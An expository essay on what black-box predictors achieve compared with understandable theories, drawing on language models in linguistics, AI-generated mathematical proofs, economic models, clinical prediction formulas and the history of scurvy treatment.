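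Kodner and colleagues reject the claim that language models are theories, because a scientific theory must provide explanations that people can interpret and language models provide only predictions. They argue that language models reveal as much about the human mind as aeroplanes do about how birds fly. They also point out that nobody can judge whether a model matches human ability without a separate account of what that ability is. For example, the usual tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one, and someone has to choose those sentences with a rule in mind.

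This seems right about the trained network. A linguist can't look at 175 billion numbers and see whether English allows a certain kind of question. She has to run the model on examples, as the physicist had to keep asking the oracle about temperatures. But Piantadosi also claims that a general-purpose learner can pick up grammar from text alone, and anyone can follow that claim. It is a theory, or part of one, and the network is evidence for it.

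In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argue that language models learn a good deal of linguistic structure and that linguists can use them to test ideas about how people learn and process language. They don't think the models replace theories of linguistic structure, because they treat them as model systems, much as biologists treat fruit flies.

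Chomsky has objected that language models would learn languages impossible for children as readily as real ones, so they can't explain why human languages are the way they are. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on ordinary English and on English altered in unnatural ways, for example by reversing or shuffling the words. The copies had more trouble learning the altered versions.

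Imry Ziv and colleagues then tested more languages and more alterations in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025). In most cases, GPT-2 learned the impossible language just as easily as the real one. The team concludes that the model doesn't share the inborn biases that shape human languages. This is fairly strong evidence about GPT-2, though newer designs might behave differently. Both teams learned something about language by using the network to test a hypothesis that hadn't come from the network.

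### Proofs found by machines

In mathematics, AI systems produce arguments as well as answers. A proof is fully explicit, so nobody has to extract it from the system, and the only question is whether people can understand it.

The geometer William Thurston discussed an early example in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to work through a huge number of cases and prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought this was because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

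Knowing that a theorem is true, seeing why it is true, and knowing how to find such proofs are different things. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 4². A few lines of algebra prove this. A picture shows why it is true, because three dots fit around the corner of a single dot to make a 2 × 2 square, five more make it 3 × 3, and so on. But someone who has seen the picture may not know how to come up with another like it.

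The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, is now an extreme case of a result that is known to be true but not understood. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Internazionale's *L’ipotesi di Riemann e le ia per la matematica* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean confirmed the proof the next day, and that one of several further checks at MIT took more than 72 hours of computing. Yet Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of the mathematicians most active in Lean, said that for the moment nobody even knew why the theorem was true.

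Within five days, a team at Anthropic had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and three mathematicians had started a project on Terence Tao's blog to rewrite it so that people can follow it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted a 265-page guide, but a central part of it still relied on the code, according to Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026). In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao had said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a proof would need new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The 17 million lines may well contain such an advance, but mathematicians can't use it elsewhere until somebody finds it.

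A computer check may not even apply to the argument people read. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, along with a computer-checked version in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So a reader who mastered all 166 pages of the paper would not have followed the argument that the computer checked. *Ernesto Sábato, la inteligencia artificial y la matemática* (la diaria, 2026) reports that the mathematician James Maynard has said the proof teaches little for now. The column also mentions Tao's proposed rule that nobody should publish a proof if its authors can't give a clear talk about it.

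### From a machine's proof to a readable one

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis became understandable much faster. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no choices can meet a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. For example, a host might have to invite Ann, invite Bob or leave out Carl, while also meeting hundreds of similar conditions. With *n* choices there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a million for 20 choices and a billion for 30. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method can avoid this kind of growth, meaning that for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

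In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that this is false. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives OpenAI's bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. The number of steps is at most about

2^( *K* · *n* · log log *n* / √log *n* ),

where *K* is a constant. The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any *c* that a defender of the hypothesis might choose. It shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, log log *n* / √log *n* is still 0.97 for a million choices and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ of them, so nobody should expect faster software from this algorithm.

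According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the company's internal model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. The site that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". But by 28 October, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted another proof. Fortnow praises them for aiming at simplicity instead of the best possible bound, and recommends starting with O'Donnell's proof to understand the result. Less than four weeks later, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026). By the end of November there was an elementary refutation (Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026).

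Fortnow's post also illustrates de Regt and Dieks's criterion. He explains that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many extra choices that it cancels the gain. (If 50 cities turned into 2,500 choices, even a much better method for 3-SAT could be slower than working on the cities directly.) Fortnow can see this without running the algorithm or calculating anything exactly, so by their criterion he understands the result.

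A result can be published before anyone has seen its consequences. On 24 November OpenAI posted an AI-written paper that determined how fast computers can multiply large grids of numbers. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that the paper's abstract also mentioned, in passing, that the number of logic gates needed to check whether all the items in a list are different grows faster than the length of the list. Computer scientists had been trying since the 1970s to prove a bound of this kind for some problem. OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed that the paper did so. Researchers outside the company spotted it, and one of them, Or Zamir, thinks it may matter more than the result in the title.

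Some of the difficulty comes from bad writing. Gasarch says in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that most of the papers OpenAI had released that month were hard to read, even for experts. Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and got one. Gasarch expects that people will produce readable and enlightening accounts of these proofs, but that this will take time.

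### What a short counterexample teaches

Length is an imperfect guide to how much a proof explains. The invariant subspace problem is whether a certain kind of transformation always maps some smaller part of its space into itself. For example, doubling widths but not heights moves most points in a plane but maps the horizontal axis onto itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that every linear transformation of a complex space with finitely many dimensions has such a line, and that mathematicians use this to break transformations into simpler pieces. For decades nobody knew whether something similar held in Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions.

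On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, which proves that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. The paper constructs a transformation of Hilbert space that maps no closed subspace into itself except the zero point and the whole space. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean version of the proof and ran it through three separate checkers (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert space rather than the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians had found counterexamples long ago. Without that check, a reader could know that the proof was valid but be wrong about what it proved.

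Chip's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the strategy. The construction joins larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, each with a transformation that sends everything to zero when repeated enough times. Small adjustments make the sequence converge to a single transformation of the infinite-dimensional space. At every finite stage, the transformation must map some subspaces into themselves, as all such transformations do, so the adjustments have to ensure that no such subspace remains in the limit. A reader can see from this outline what the difficult part of the proof has to achieve.

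Other counterexamples teach much less. In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an almost 90-year-old claim about when a function built from polynomials can be reversed, by finding a formula for which it fails. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports the mathematician Andrew Blumberg's comment that it "tells us essentially nothing" beyond the fact that there are a lot of polynomials and machines are better at checking them. That is a bit harsh, since people trying to prove the conjecture learned that they should stop. But a formula on its own gives no hint about which other formulas would work, whereas people can change a step in a method of construction and see what happens.

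### How such proofs are found

People who understand a proof may still be unable to find the next one. Impagliazzo told the news agency AFP that he would have preferred a human to refute his hypothesis, someone who could explain the thinking behind the refutation. In the interview, which appeared in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, he said that mathematicians who solve a problem also share the thought process behind the solution, which is often worth more than the solution. He thinks the closest substitute for that thought process is access to the AI model, which the companies control.

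thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length a letter from Alpöge that supplies part of what Impagliazzo misses. Alpöge had wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered the work to a comparable situation for the prime numbers. The argument builds on an earlier one by Stepanov, which solved a related problem but relied on a device that is hard to find among whole numbers. Claude suggested how long a chain of other operations would be needed to replace it. A number theorist could learn from this where to look next. But the letter conveys Alpöge's surprise at Claude's suggestions better than it explains how Claude arrived at them.

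Human mathematicians don't always share their thinking either. In the 1970s Thurston proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in the usual style, for readers who already thought as he did. He admitted in his essay that he had driven most people out of the field within a few years, although plenty of interesting questions remained. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining how he thought about them, and many other mathematicians joined in and proved theorems of their own.

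## How far an imperfect theory falls short of the best policy

Unlike proofs, most theories are only roughly right, so people who follow one may do worse than a black box that nobody understands. How much worse depends on the task and on how we measure performance. The chess ending of king and rook against king, one of the simplest, is a good test because researchers have fully worked out both perfect play and a method that people can learn.

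With perfect play, White wins this ending in at most 16 moves, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chess (King-Rook vs. King)* (1994). Janičić, Marić and Maliković (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains*, studied a readable method adapted from one by the computer scientist Ivan Bratko. A rook controls a whole row and a whole column, so it can shut the black king into a rectangle in one corner of the board. White plays the first of these rules that applies:

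1. Give checkmate.
2. Prepare checkmate for the next move.
3. Move the rook so that the rectangle gets smaller.
4. Bring the white king closer to the square next to the rook on the black king's side.
5. Make a king move that keeps the rectangle the same size and takes the king no further from the rook.
6. Put the rook beside the white king.
7. Move the rook to a safe square on the edge of the board.

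The full rules add conditions, for example that the black king must not be able to capture the rook. The third rule alone covers about two thirds of the 175,168 positions with White to move.

Janičić and colleagues proved that this method wins from all of them. White needs the last two rules only in the first three moves. After that, in every three moves, either the rectangle shrinks or it stays the same size while the white king gets closer to the square beside the rook. Neither change can continue forever, so the black king runs out of room. A computer can also check every position in about five seconds, and they found mistakes in an early version of the program this way. But they say the check did not help them understand better why the method works. With small changes, their proof covers square boards of any size from 4 × 4 upwards.

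The method can take as many as 33 moves. Perfect play from the same position would take at most 16, so the method wastes at least 17. Its regret is positive if we count moves but zero if we count wins, even in a tournament, because 33 moves is well within the limit of 50. Bramer (1979), in *Testing Correctness of Strategies in Game-Playing Programs*, called strategies of this kind "correct" as opposed to "optimal". The extra moves might matter to a player with ten seconds left on the clock, but most players don't need to worry about them.

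### The completeness of a theory

Theories of human behaviour are harder to grade, because even the best possible forecast of what someone will do is often wrong. A method that predicts 55% of the movements of a share price correctly is very good, while one that predicts 55% of the Earth's movements correctly is hopeless. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore proposed comparing a theory's error with two others, the error of a naive guess and the smallest error that anyone could achieve with the same information. (The journal version is *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022).) They define

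completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error).

Suppose the naive error is 100, the theory's error is 60 and the best achievable error is 50. The theory removes 40 of the 50 removable points of error, so it is 80% complete. The remaining 20% is its regret as a share of the possible improvement.

A black box supplies the lowest achievable error. In one experiment, 179 students in Zurich stated the sure payment they thought was worth as much as each of 50 two-outcome lotteries, giving 8,906 answers in all. Fudenberg and colleagues averaged the answers for each lottery in a table and used it to predict answers they had left out of the averages. With enough answers per lottery, no method that uses only the prizes and the odds can predict noticeably better than this table, even though the table contains no theory.

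They compared it with expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each prize by its probability, and prospect theory, in which people also treat losses differently from gains and distort probabilities. With the numbers that best fitted these students, a 5% chance of a lottery's first prize counts as about 10%, and a 95% chance as only about 70%.

| What the theory predicts | Theory | Naive error | Theory's error | Best achievable error | Completeness |
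|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a lottery | Expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Value of a lottery | Prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| First move in a new game | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First move when one choice is much the best against a random opponent | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |

Cognitive hierarchy theory assumes that some players choose at random, others respond to those players, others respond to both groups, and so on. Fudenberg and colleagues also asked people to make up sequences of eight coin flips and tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. The best theory of how people misjudge randomness was only 24% complete.

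These percentages are more useful than the raw errors. Nearly all of prospect theory's error of 67.38 comes from differences between people that no description of a lottery could predict, so a researcher who wants better predictions should collect new information, such as how each person valued other lotteries. For the coin flips, researchers can still learn much more from the information they already have.

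A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reports that prospect theory scores only 0.28 for lotteries with two outcomes, on a scale where 0 means a theory can fit any pattern of answers. Its 95% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, tested this by predicting the Zurich students' valuations using plausible settings for each theory from earlier studies, instead of fitting the theories to the students' answers. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, expected utility kept 85% of its much smaller amount, and a third theory, disappointment aversion, kept only 3%. So fitting accounts for about a third of prospect theory's success with these lotteries, and the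 rest comes from what economists believed before seeing the data.

### Finding where a theory fails

When a theory scores low, researchers can look for what it is missing in the cases that the black box gets right and the theory gets wrong. Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang did this with a theory that people choose whatever pays best on average against an opponent who plays at random. Suppose one choice pays 100, 0 or 0, depending on what the opponent does, and another always pays 30. The theory predicts the first choice, which averages 33. In many of the games the theory got wrong, people had avoided risky choices like this one. Adding a dislike of risk made the theory as accurate as the black box, and the revised theory also predicted play in new games well.

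Liang describes a similar repair to a theory of repeated games that was only about 30% complete. Researchers examined which inputs mattered most to a more accurate black box, and found that players sorted their possible moves into two classes and tended not to repeat a move from the same class. With this pattern added, the theory predicted as well as the best black box. Researchers have also built a program that searches for choices expected utility theory can't explain. It rediscovered the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that violates the theory, and found new violations that later appeared in experiments.

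In each case the program narrowed the search, but a person had to look at the games and think of risk. Likewise, people had to supply the word "well-groomed" for the photographs of defendants. Liang thinks language models may eventually take over this step, though she notes that explanations learned from existing research may not go beyond that research.

### Formulas that beat the expert

So far we have used the black box's performance as the standard for a theory to reach. But when the black box is a human expert, a very simple theory derived from that expert often does better than the expert.

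The American psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed this in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). He used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had read the personality test results of 861 patients and rated how likely each was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of test scores that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings, without using the correct diagnoses to choose the weights. On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 with the correct diagnoses, and the formulas that imitated them correlated 0.31.

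The formula wins because it is consistent. A psychologist who sees the same results on two different days may rate them differently because of tiredness, mood or the previous patient. We can treat each rating as the formula's output plus a remainder. If the remainder has nothing to do with the true diagnosis, then

expert's accuracy = formula's accuracy × correlation between expert and formula.

If a formula has an accuracy of 0.31 and a correlation of 0.9 with the expert, and the rest of the expert's judgment is noise, then the expert's accuracy is 0.28. In practice the rest also includes real insights that a weighted sum can't express, such as that two scores matter only in combination. The formula is more accurate than the expert when removing the noise improves accuracy more than losing the insights reduces it.

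Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, then found that the expert's weights hardly mattered. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared formulas fitted to experts with formulas that had random weights, as long as each measure counted in the right direction, and with formulas that gave every measure equal weight. These are the average correlations with the true outcome for Goldberg's patients and for graduate students whom a university committee had rated before admission:

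| Outcome | Expert | Formula fitted to expert | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The formula fitted to the admissions committee beat the committee but lost to random weights, so it evidently had not captured any subtle wisdom of the committee's. The experts' useful contribution was knowing which measures mattered and in which direction, which anyone can write down. Martin Yu and Nathan Kuncel repeated the comparison in 2020 with experts who had assessed candidates for management jobs. In two of their three samples, all 10,000 random formulas beat the experts, and in the third, 77% did.

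Later reviews support the general finding. Esther Kaufmann and Werner Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016) combined studies of formulas fitted to people's judgments and found that the formulas predicted better than the people overall. It found no clear evidence that this advantage depended on the field or the people's expertise. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies comparing experts with mechanical rules of all kinds, including rules fitted to the true outcomes. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies.

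Most of these studies concern patients, students and other people whose futures are hard to predict, and the experts usually had much the same information as the formula. An expert with more information can do better than the formula. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that correctly predicts that a man will go to the cinema on his usual night, until he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the broken leg should ignore the formula. But experts too often believe they have found such an exception, and overrule the formula when it is right.

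### Readable models and opaque ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models can often match opaque machine-learning models too. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its formula is secret and may use more than a hundred pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues had found a rule that was about as accurate on data from Florida. It predicts another arrest within two years if the defendant

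- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, or
- has more than three previous offences.

She gives a general reason to expect such rules. When data are noisy, many models fit them about equally well, and a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. She also objects to the usual alternative of keeping the black box and attaching an explanation. An explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it, while one that agrees only 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and people can't tell which cases those are.

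Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) supports her about COMPAS. The secret program was right about 65% of the time, and a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. But matching a program that does no better than a two-input formula is a weak test of readable models. In a harder test, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of readable model with seven standard machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. The readable models add up a separate curve for each input, so a person can see what each input contributes. Kruschel and colleagues found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

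All these data came in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income, and Rudin makes her claim mainly about data of this kind. Opaque models have since improved even on tables. Hollmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, beat earlier methods by a wide margin on tables with up to 10,000 rows. For photographs and language, where a single pixel or letter means little, no fully readable model performs nearly as well as the best networks. A court or bank with a table of data should follow Rudin's advice and at least try a readable model first, but the evidence doesn't support extending that advice to every task.

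Theories of decisions fall between these cases. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths report in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that prospect theory predicted choices as well as an unrestricted neural network when people's dislike of losses and distortion of probabilities could vary with the context. The theory needed this added complexity to match the network, but psychologists could still recognise its form.

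### Two mathematical limits

Some tasks may have no simple theory that does well. Shane Legg proved a version of this in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) for programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Legg showed that if a predictor eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence with a complexity of up to *n*, the predictor itself must have a complexity of at least about *n*.

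The proof works by turning a predictor against itself:

1. Take any predictor.
2. Write a program that runs the predictor, waits for its next prediction and outputs the opposite.
3. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so its sequence is only slightly more complex.
4. The predictor gets every digit of that sequence wrong.

A predictor that starts with 0 and then always expects the last digit to repeat gets every digit of the simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on wrong. A longer predictor could handle this sequence, but a program slightly longer than that predictor would generate a sequence that defeats it too. Legg also proved that powerful predictors exist, but that beyond some level of complexity, no given system of mathematics can prove how powerful any of them is.

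This limit applies equally to black boxes, but a black box can be as long as it needs to be, while people can't read a theory of a billion lines. The result is about the worst case, though, because it requires a predictor to learn to predict *every* sequence up to some complexity, including those designed to defeat it. Planetary orbits don't seem to be designed that way. A short learning program can also become a complex predictor by learning from a lot of data. Legg's theorem therefore rules out a simple method that predicts everything, but not a simple theory of planets, or even a simple theory of how to learn.

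The other limit concerns tasks that do have a simple theory. Reichman and colleagues argue that finding this theory may take too much computing, even though finding an accurate black box is easy. Their example is a rule that counts features. Suppose someone buys a car whenever it has at least two of three features: it is electric, it is white and it is cheap. We could also describe this buyer with decimal weights, say 0.9 for electric, 0.4 for white and 0.6 for cheap, and predict a purchase when the weights of the car's features add up to at least 1. Both rules give the same answer for all eight possible cars, but only the counting rule is easy to read.

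With three features, anyone can get from the weights to the rule by trying all the possibilities. With 50 features, there are about a thousand trillion ways to choose which of them count. Standard methods can quickly find decimal weights that fit a buyer's past choices. Finding a counting rule that fits them is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, including 3-SAT, for which nobody has one. (The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 are not fast in this sense.)

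This is again a worst-case result, and it assumes that the researcher has only a list of past choices. A researcher who can question the buyer has a much easier job. She can start with a car that has all 50 features and remove them one at a time until the buyer refuses. The last accepted car has exactly as many relevant features as the buyer requires, and the refused car has one too few. She can then test each feature by removing it from the accepted car or, if that car lacks it, adding it to the refused one. The buyer's answer changes only if the feature is relevant, so about a hundred questions are enough to find the whole rule. If she questions a black box instead, this method works only if the black box is right about every car she describes, including cars that nobody makes. A black box that is accurate only about ordinary cars may give her the wrong rule.

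### Like momentum or like fitness

Researchers in AI safety have argued about whether good reasoning itself has a precise theory. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the debate its usual name in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on the dispute's history. Ngo contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact definition, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo used "realism about rationality" for the view that reasoning is more like momentum. He was sceptical of this view, and therefore of research that starts from mathematically ideal reasoners.

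Abram Demski, who did research of that kind at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that he also thought rationality was closer to fitness, but he didn't think this made a theory less valuable. Biologists can't calculate an animal's fitness from a simple equation, but they would be much worse off without the theory of evolution. They have also built further theories on the idea of fitness, such as the explanation of why animals help their relatives.

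Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the real question was how much people can build on a theory. A programmer can add two numbers without thinking about the circuits that do it, because the addition practically always works. This lets engineers build layer upon layer until they have a search engine. A rough theory supports only conclusions close to it, such as the prediction that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. If each layer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, ten layers are all right only about 35% of the time. Shah guessed that no theory of rationality would be precise enough to build on in this way. Demski agreed that this described their disagreement well.

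Part of reasoning already seems to meet Shah's standard. Probability theory is exact, and people have built statistics on it, and clinical trials and insurance on statistics. But it doesn't tell a doctor which diseases to consider in the first place, and a theory of that might be much looser. The range of completeness scores, from 24% for imaginary coin flips to 95% for lotteries, also suggests that how people think may have a good theory in one area and a poor one in another. (Those scores concern how people do reason, while Ngo and Demski were mostly arguing about how an agent should.)

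Ngo also doubted that the ideal case makes sense. One animal can be fitter than another without there being such a thing as a perfectly fit animal, and he suspected that perfect rationality was similar. Demski partly agreed, but he described much of his institute's work as trying to adapt an idealised theory to reasoners with limited time and memory.

Ngo later wrote, in a comment on Alex_Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), that he now holds something very close to the view he had criticised, and that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He also endorsed a broad study of thinking that includes Turing's work on computation, Darwin's on evolution and Chomsky's on syntax, and wanted to add game theory. Some of these theories are as exact as the theory of momentum and others are about as loose as the theory of fitness, so a person could support such a study without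 expecting a single equation for good reasoning.

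## What a theory gives that skill does not

People reason well enough without an exact theory of reasoning, and many other skills seem to need no theory. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a traveller with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will get there as well as one who knows the way. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts this but argues that people who copy a method without understanding it may struggle to adapt it when the situation changes.

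Defenders of theory say that people can share it, use it to foresee when a successful method will stop working, and find new questions through it. These benefits matter little to someone who only wants results and has a method that always works under conditions that never change. The benefits are easier to judge in cases where people relied on a method for decades before they understood it.

### The cure that the navy lost

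People who eat no vitamin C for a few months develop scurvy. Their gums bleed, old wounds reopen and eventually they die. In the eighteenth century, scurvy killed more British sailors than battle did.

In 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, ran one of the first controlled trials in medicine. According to *Scurvy*, a history of the disease, he divided 12 sick sailors into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy along with their food.

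| Daily remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Two oranges and a lemon | Fast recovery, with one man fit for duty after six days |
| A quart of cider | Slight improvement |
| Drops of dilute sulphuric acid | Little or none |
| Vinegar | Little or none |
| Half a pint of seawater | Little or none |
| A paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients | Little or none |

Two of the failed remedies were acids, which was a good reason to doubt that lemons work because they are sour, but many doctors went on believing this for more than a century.

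Lind had found a cure but did not know why it worked. In his treatise of 1753 he blamed scurvy largely on damp air, which he thought blocked perspiration. He also suggested boiling citrus juice down to a syrup so that it would keep, which destroys much of the vitamin C. Captain James Cook relied on sauerkraut and reported that he had lost none of his 112 men to scurvy on his voyage of 1772–75. But Cook also took on fresh food wherever he could land, so his record couldn't show how much the sauerkraut had helped.

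In 1794 the *Suffolk* sailed to India with lemon juice in the crew's daily grog. No one died of scurvy during the 23 weeks at sea, and the navy began to issue lemon juice to the whole fleet the next year. Scurvy soon became rare.

In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the British West Indies, and hardly anyone thought the change mattered. In the 1780s Gillespie, in *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, had urged the navy to stock the juice of "limes or lemons" without preferring either, and had described a captured Dutch ship carrying over 1,200 gallons of lime juice. Limes are also at least as sour as lemons, so people who thought the acid was the cure had no reason to worry.

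In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London compared lemon and lime juice on animals. Fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as strong against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, and preserved lime juice was almost useless. About 10 milligrams of vitamin C a day will prevent scurvy. An ounce of fresh lemon juice contains about 13 milligrams, so an ounce of fresh lime juice, at a quarter of the strength, would provide only about 3 milligrams.

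The navy stopped supplying an effective remedy for scurvy at about the time steamships made most voyages too short for the disease to develop. Its record remained excellent, so it didn't notice the problem.

Polar explorers still spent many months without fresh food. George Nares took plenty of lime juice on his Arctic expedition of 1875–76, but about half of his roughly 120 men got scurvy. An official inquiry blamed him for sending out sledge parties without the juice, although men who had drunk it all winter fell ill within weeks of setting out.

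When lime juice failed, doctors could always find another explanation. *Addenda to the Report of a Case of Scurvy* describes two men on a polar voyage who took it for similar symptoms. One soon improved and the other didn't, and the report suggests that the second man was too worried about his family and the local people to benefit. Successes were just as hard to interpret. When the crew of HMS *Investigator* stayed free of scurvy for nearly three years in the Arctic, *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy*, an 1859 notice, credited measures such as dry decks, daily sea-bathing and cheerfulness.

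By the end of the nineteenth century, the evidence seemed to count against the idea that fruit and vegetables prevented scurvy. Hart (1894), in *The Hospital Nursing Supplement*, found it strange that the salts and acids in vegetables did not prevent the disease when people took them separately. Explorers who ate fresh bear or seal meat stayed healthy without any fruit. Fresh meat contains a little vitamin C, which long cooking and canning destroy. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) called the belief in vegetables and lime juice "an article of medical faith". According to a rival theory, scurvy was poisoning by tainted tinned meat.

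The doctor on Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expedition of 1901–04 held this theory. According to *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise*, scurvy received far more attention in discussions of hygiene before departure than frostbite or snow blindness did. Scott's men still got scurvy, and their recovery when they ate fresh seal meat fitted both theories.

In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, found that guinea pigs fed a diet of grain developed scurvy. Their choice of animal was lucky, because guinea pigs, unlike most animals, can't make their own vitamin C. Researchers could now test within weeks whether a food prevented scurvy. *Vitamin C fortification* traces the last steps, in which Albert Szent-Györgyi extracted a sugar-like substance and W. A. Waugh and Charles King obtained it from lemon juice. By 1932 they had identified it as vitamin C.

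Sailors could easily pass on the instruction "drink lemon juice" without a theory. But nobody could tell them which part of it mattered, so they couldn't tell a good substitute from a bad one. Someone who knew about vitamin C would have asked how much of it limes contain and whether it survives bottling. The case therefore strongly supports the claim that people can use a theory to foresee failure. It also shows that a false theory can be worse than none, because a navy that had gone on buying the same lemons out of habit would have kept its cure.

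### Models of parts and models of behaviour

In *Gears vs Behavior*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a similar difference. He imagines a box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other, and a competition to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's. With hundreds of thousands of measurements, the winning program predicts the wheel's rotation almost perfectly, but it contains no information about what is inside the box.

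The box could contain three gears in a row, or five. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so with any odd number of gears the last one turns the same way as the first. Its speed relative to the first depends only on how many teeth those two gears have, because the effects of the gears between them cancel out. Nobody can tell the two boxes apart by measuring ordinary cranking.

Wentworth calls a model "gears-level" if it makes predictions about the inside of a system that someone could refute by opening it up, even if all its predictions about outward behaviour were right. Such a model is useful when something changes. If somebody replaces the hand crank with a motor, the program has to predict speeds it has never seen. The program also has no information about a switch that nobody has ever pressed, but a mechanic can look inside the box and see that the switch disconnects two gears.

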